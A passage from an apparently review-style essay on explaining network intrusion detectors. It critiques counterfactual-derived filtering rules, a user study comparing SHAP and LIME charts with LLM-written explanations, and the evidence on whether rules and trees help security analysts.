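They tried this on two attacks left out of the detector's training data. For an attack that floods its target through LDAP directory servers, one rule requires a protocol number above 3 and no higher than 11 and at least one ACK flag, and sets limits on three other features. TCP is number 6 and UDP is 17, so the rule lets some TCP traffic through and excludes all UDP. A filter based on this rule alone would stop a UDP flood, but it would also block ordinary DNS lookups.

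Some rules are also hard to read. One rule for the other attack includes "proto>25" and "proto<27", where the numbers are codes the software assigned to protocol names. Together, the conditions select a single protocol, but an analyst would need the list of codes to identify it.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu also trained a tree on real benign flows instead of counterfactuals. They prefer the counterfactual rules because the features in them seem more specific to each attack. But a filter has to let real traffic through, and the counterfactuals are a poor guide to real traffic because they are generated flows, some of them impossible. In the abstract, they describe the rules as effective at filtering out attacks, but they later acknowledge that they did not test this. Before using the rules, an analyst would need to measure how much benign traffic they block.

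### Feature scores rewritten as prose

Another way to make explanations more useful is to have a language model turn a chart of scores into a few paragraphs. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP and LIME charts with text that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote from the same scores. The scores explained a random forest that classified traffic using only six features. Of the 38 participants, 15 had basic knowledge of cybersecurity, 17 had intermediate knowledge and six had advanced knowledge.

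| Participants' judgement | Charts only | GPT-5 text | GPT-OSS-20B text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| Suitable for technical readers | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| Preferred overall | 3 | 22 | 13 |

Participants clearly preferred the text, and GPT-OSS-20B can run on an organization's own computers, so alert data can stay within the organization. But slightly more participants considered the charts suitable for technical readers than said the same of GPT-5's text. The study measured preferences, and participants did not have to decide whether an alert was real.

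Freitas and colleagues also asked the language models to explain the forests without SHAP or LIME scores. They gave the models descriptions of the features, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions, and asked which features mattered most. On average, GPT-5 named two of the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, and GPT-OSS-20B named one. On the dataset with six features, picking three at random would match 1.5 on average, so GPT-5's result was barely better than chance and GPT-OSS-20B's was worse than chance. Without access to the forests, the models could do little more than guess which features a sensible detector would use. Both overrated the user agent, the text that identifies a browser, although its SHAP score was close to zero.

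Giving the models the scores should prevent most such guesses. Freitas and colleagues say that it made the explanations much more faithful, but they give no figures. They also treat SHAP and LIME as correct because the two mostly agreed, which is weak evidence of fidelity. If a score is wrong, an explanation that repeats it accurately is also wrong. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, the decisive sign had a Shapley value of zero, so an accurate summary of the scores would lead the analyst to think that this sign did not matter.

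Prose can also add claims that the scores don't support. Given scores of 0.45 for unanswered SYN packets and 0.35 for a rare port, a language model might write that the flow was suspicious "because it combined" the two. That is true of only one of the two detectors that share these scores. A reader of the bar chart might make the same mistake, but a fluent sentence makes it easier to make, especially for novices like those in Rajhans's study. A safer design would show the scores beside the text and have the language model describe only what a query to the detector has confirmed.

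### Whether rules and trees do better

Some evidence suggests that analysts find rules and trees helpful, but it is as limited as the evidence for scores. Nadeem and colleagues describe a dashboard that showed an approximate decision path for each alert, which security analysts generally found helpful. They are more critical of another tool, which let malware analysts explore the paths of about 100 trees in a random forest, because so many paths made the model no easier to understand. Extracted rulesets with thousands of rules would presumably have the same problem, unless the software showed only the matching rule.

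None of these studies tested whether people make more correct decisions about the same alerts with rules or trees than with SHAP or LIME. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Rajhans's counterfactuals. Much like a rule, each one named a condition that had made an alert more urgent, such as a source address on a list of known threats. People who saw the counterfactuals made more correct decisions than those who saw a confidence bar, but nobody saw feature scores like those SHAP and LIME produce.

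Rules do have a practical advantage. An analyst can follow the other branches of a small tree to find which changes would clear an alert, without a diffusion model. With SHAP scores, the analyst would have to query the detector again. But a tree that tests the SYN error rate and the number of recent connections would flag the crashed web server for the same reasons as the flood, so the analyst would still have to check whether the server was running.
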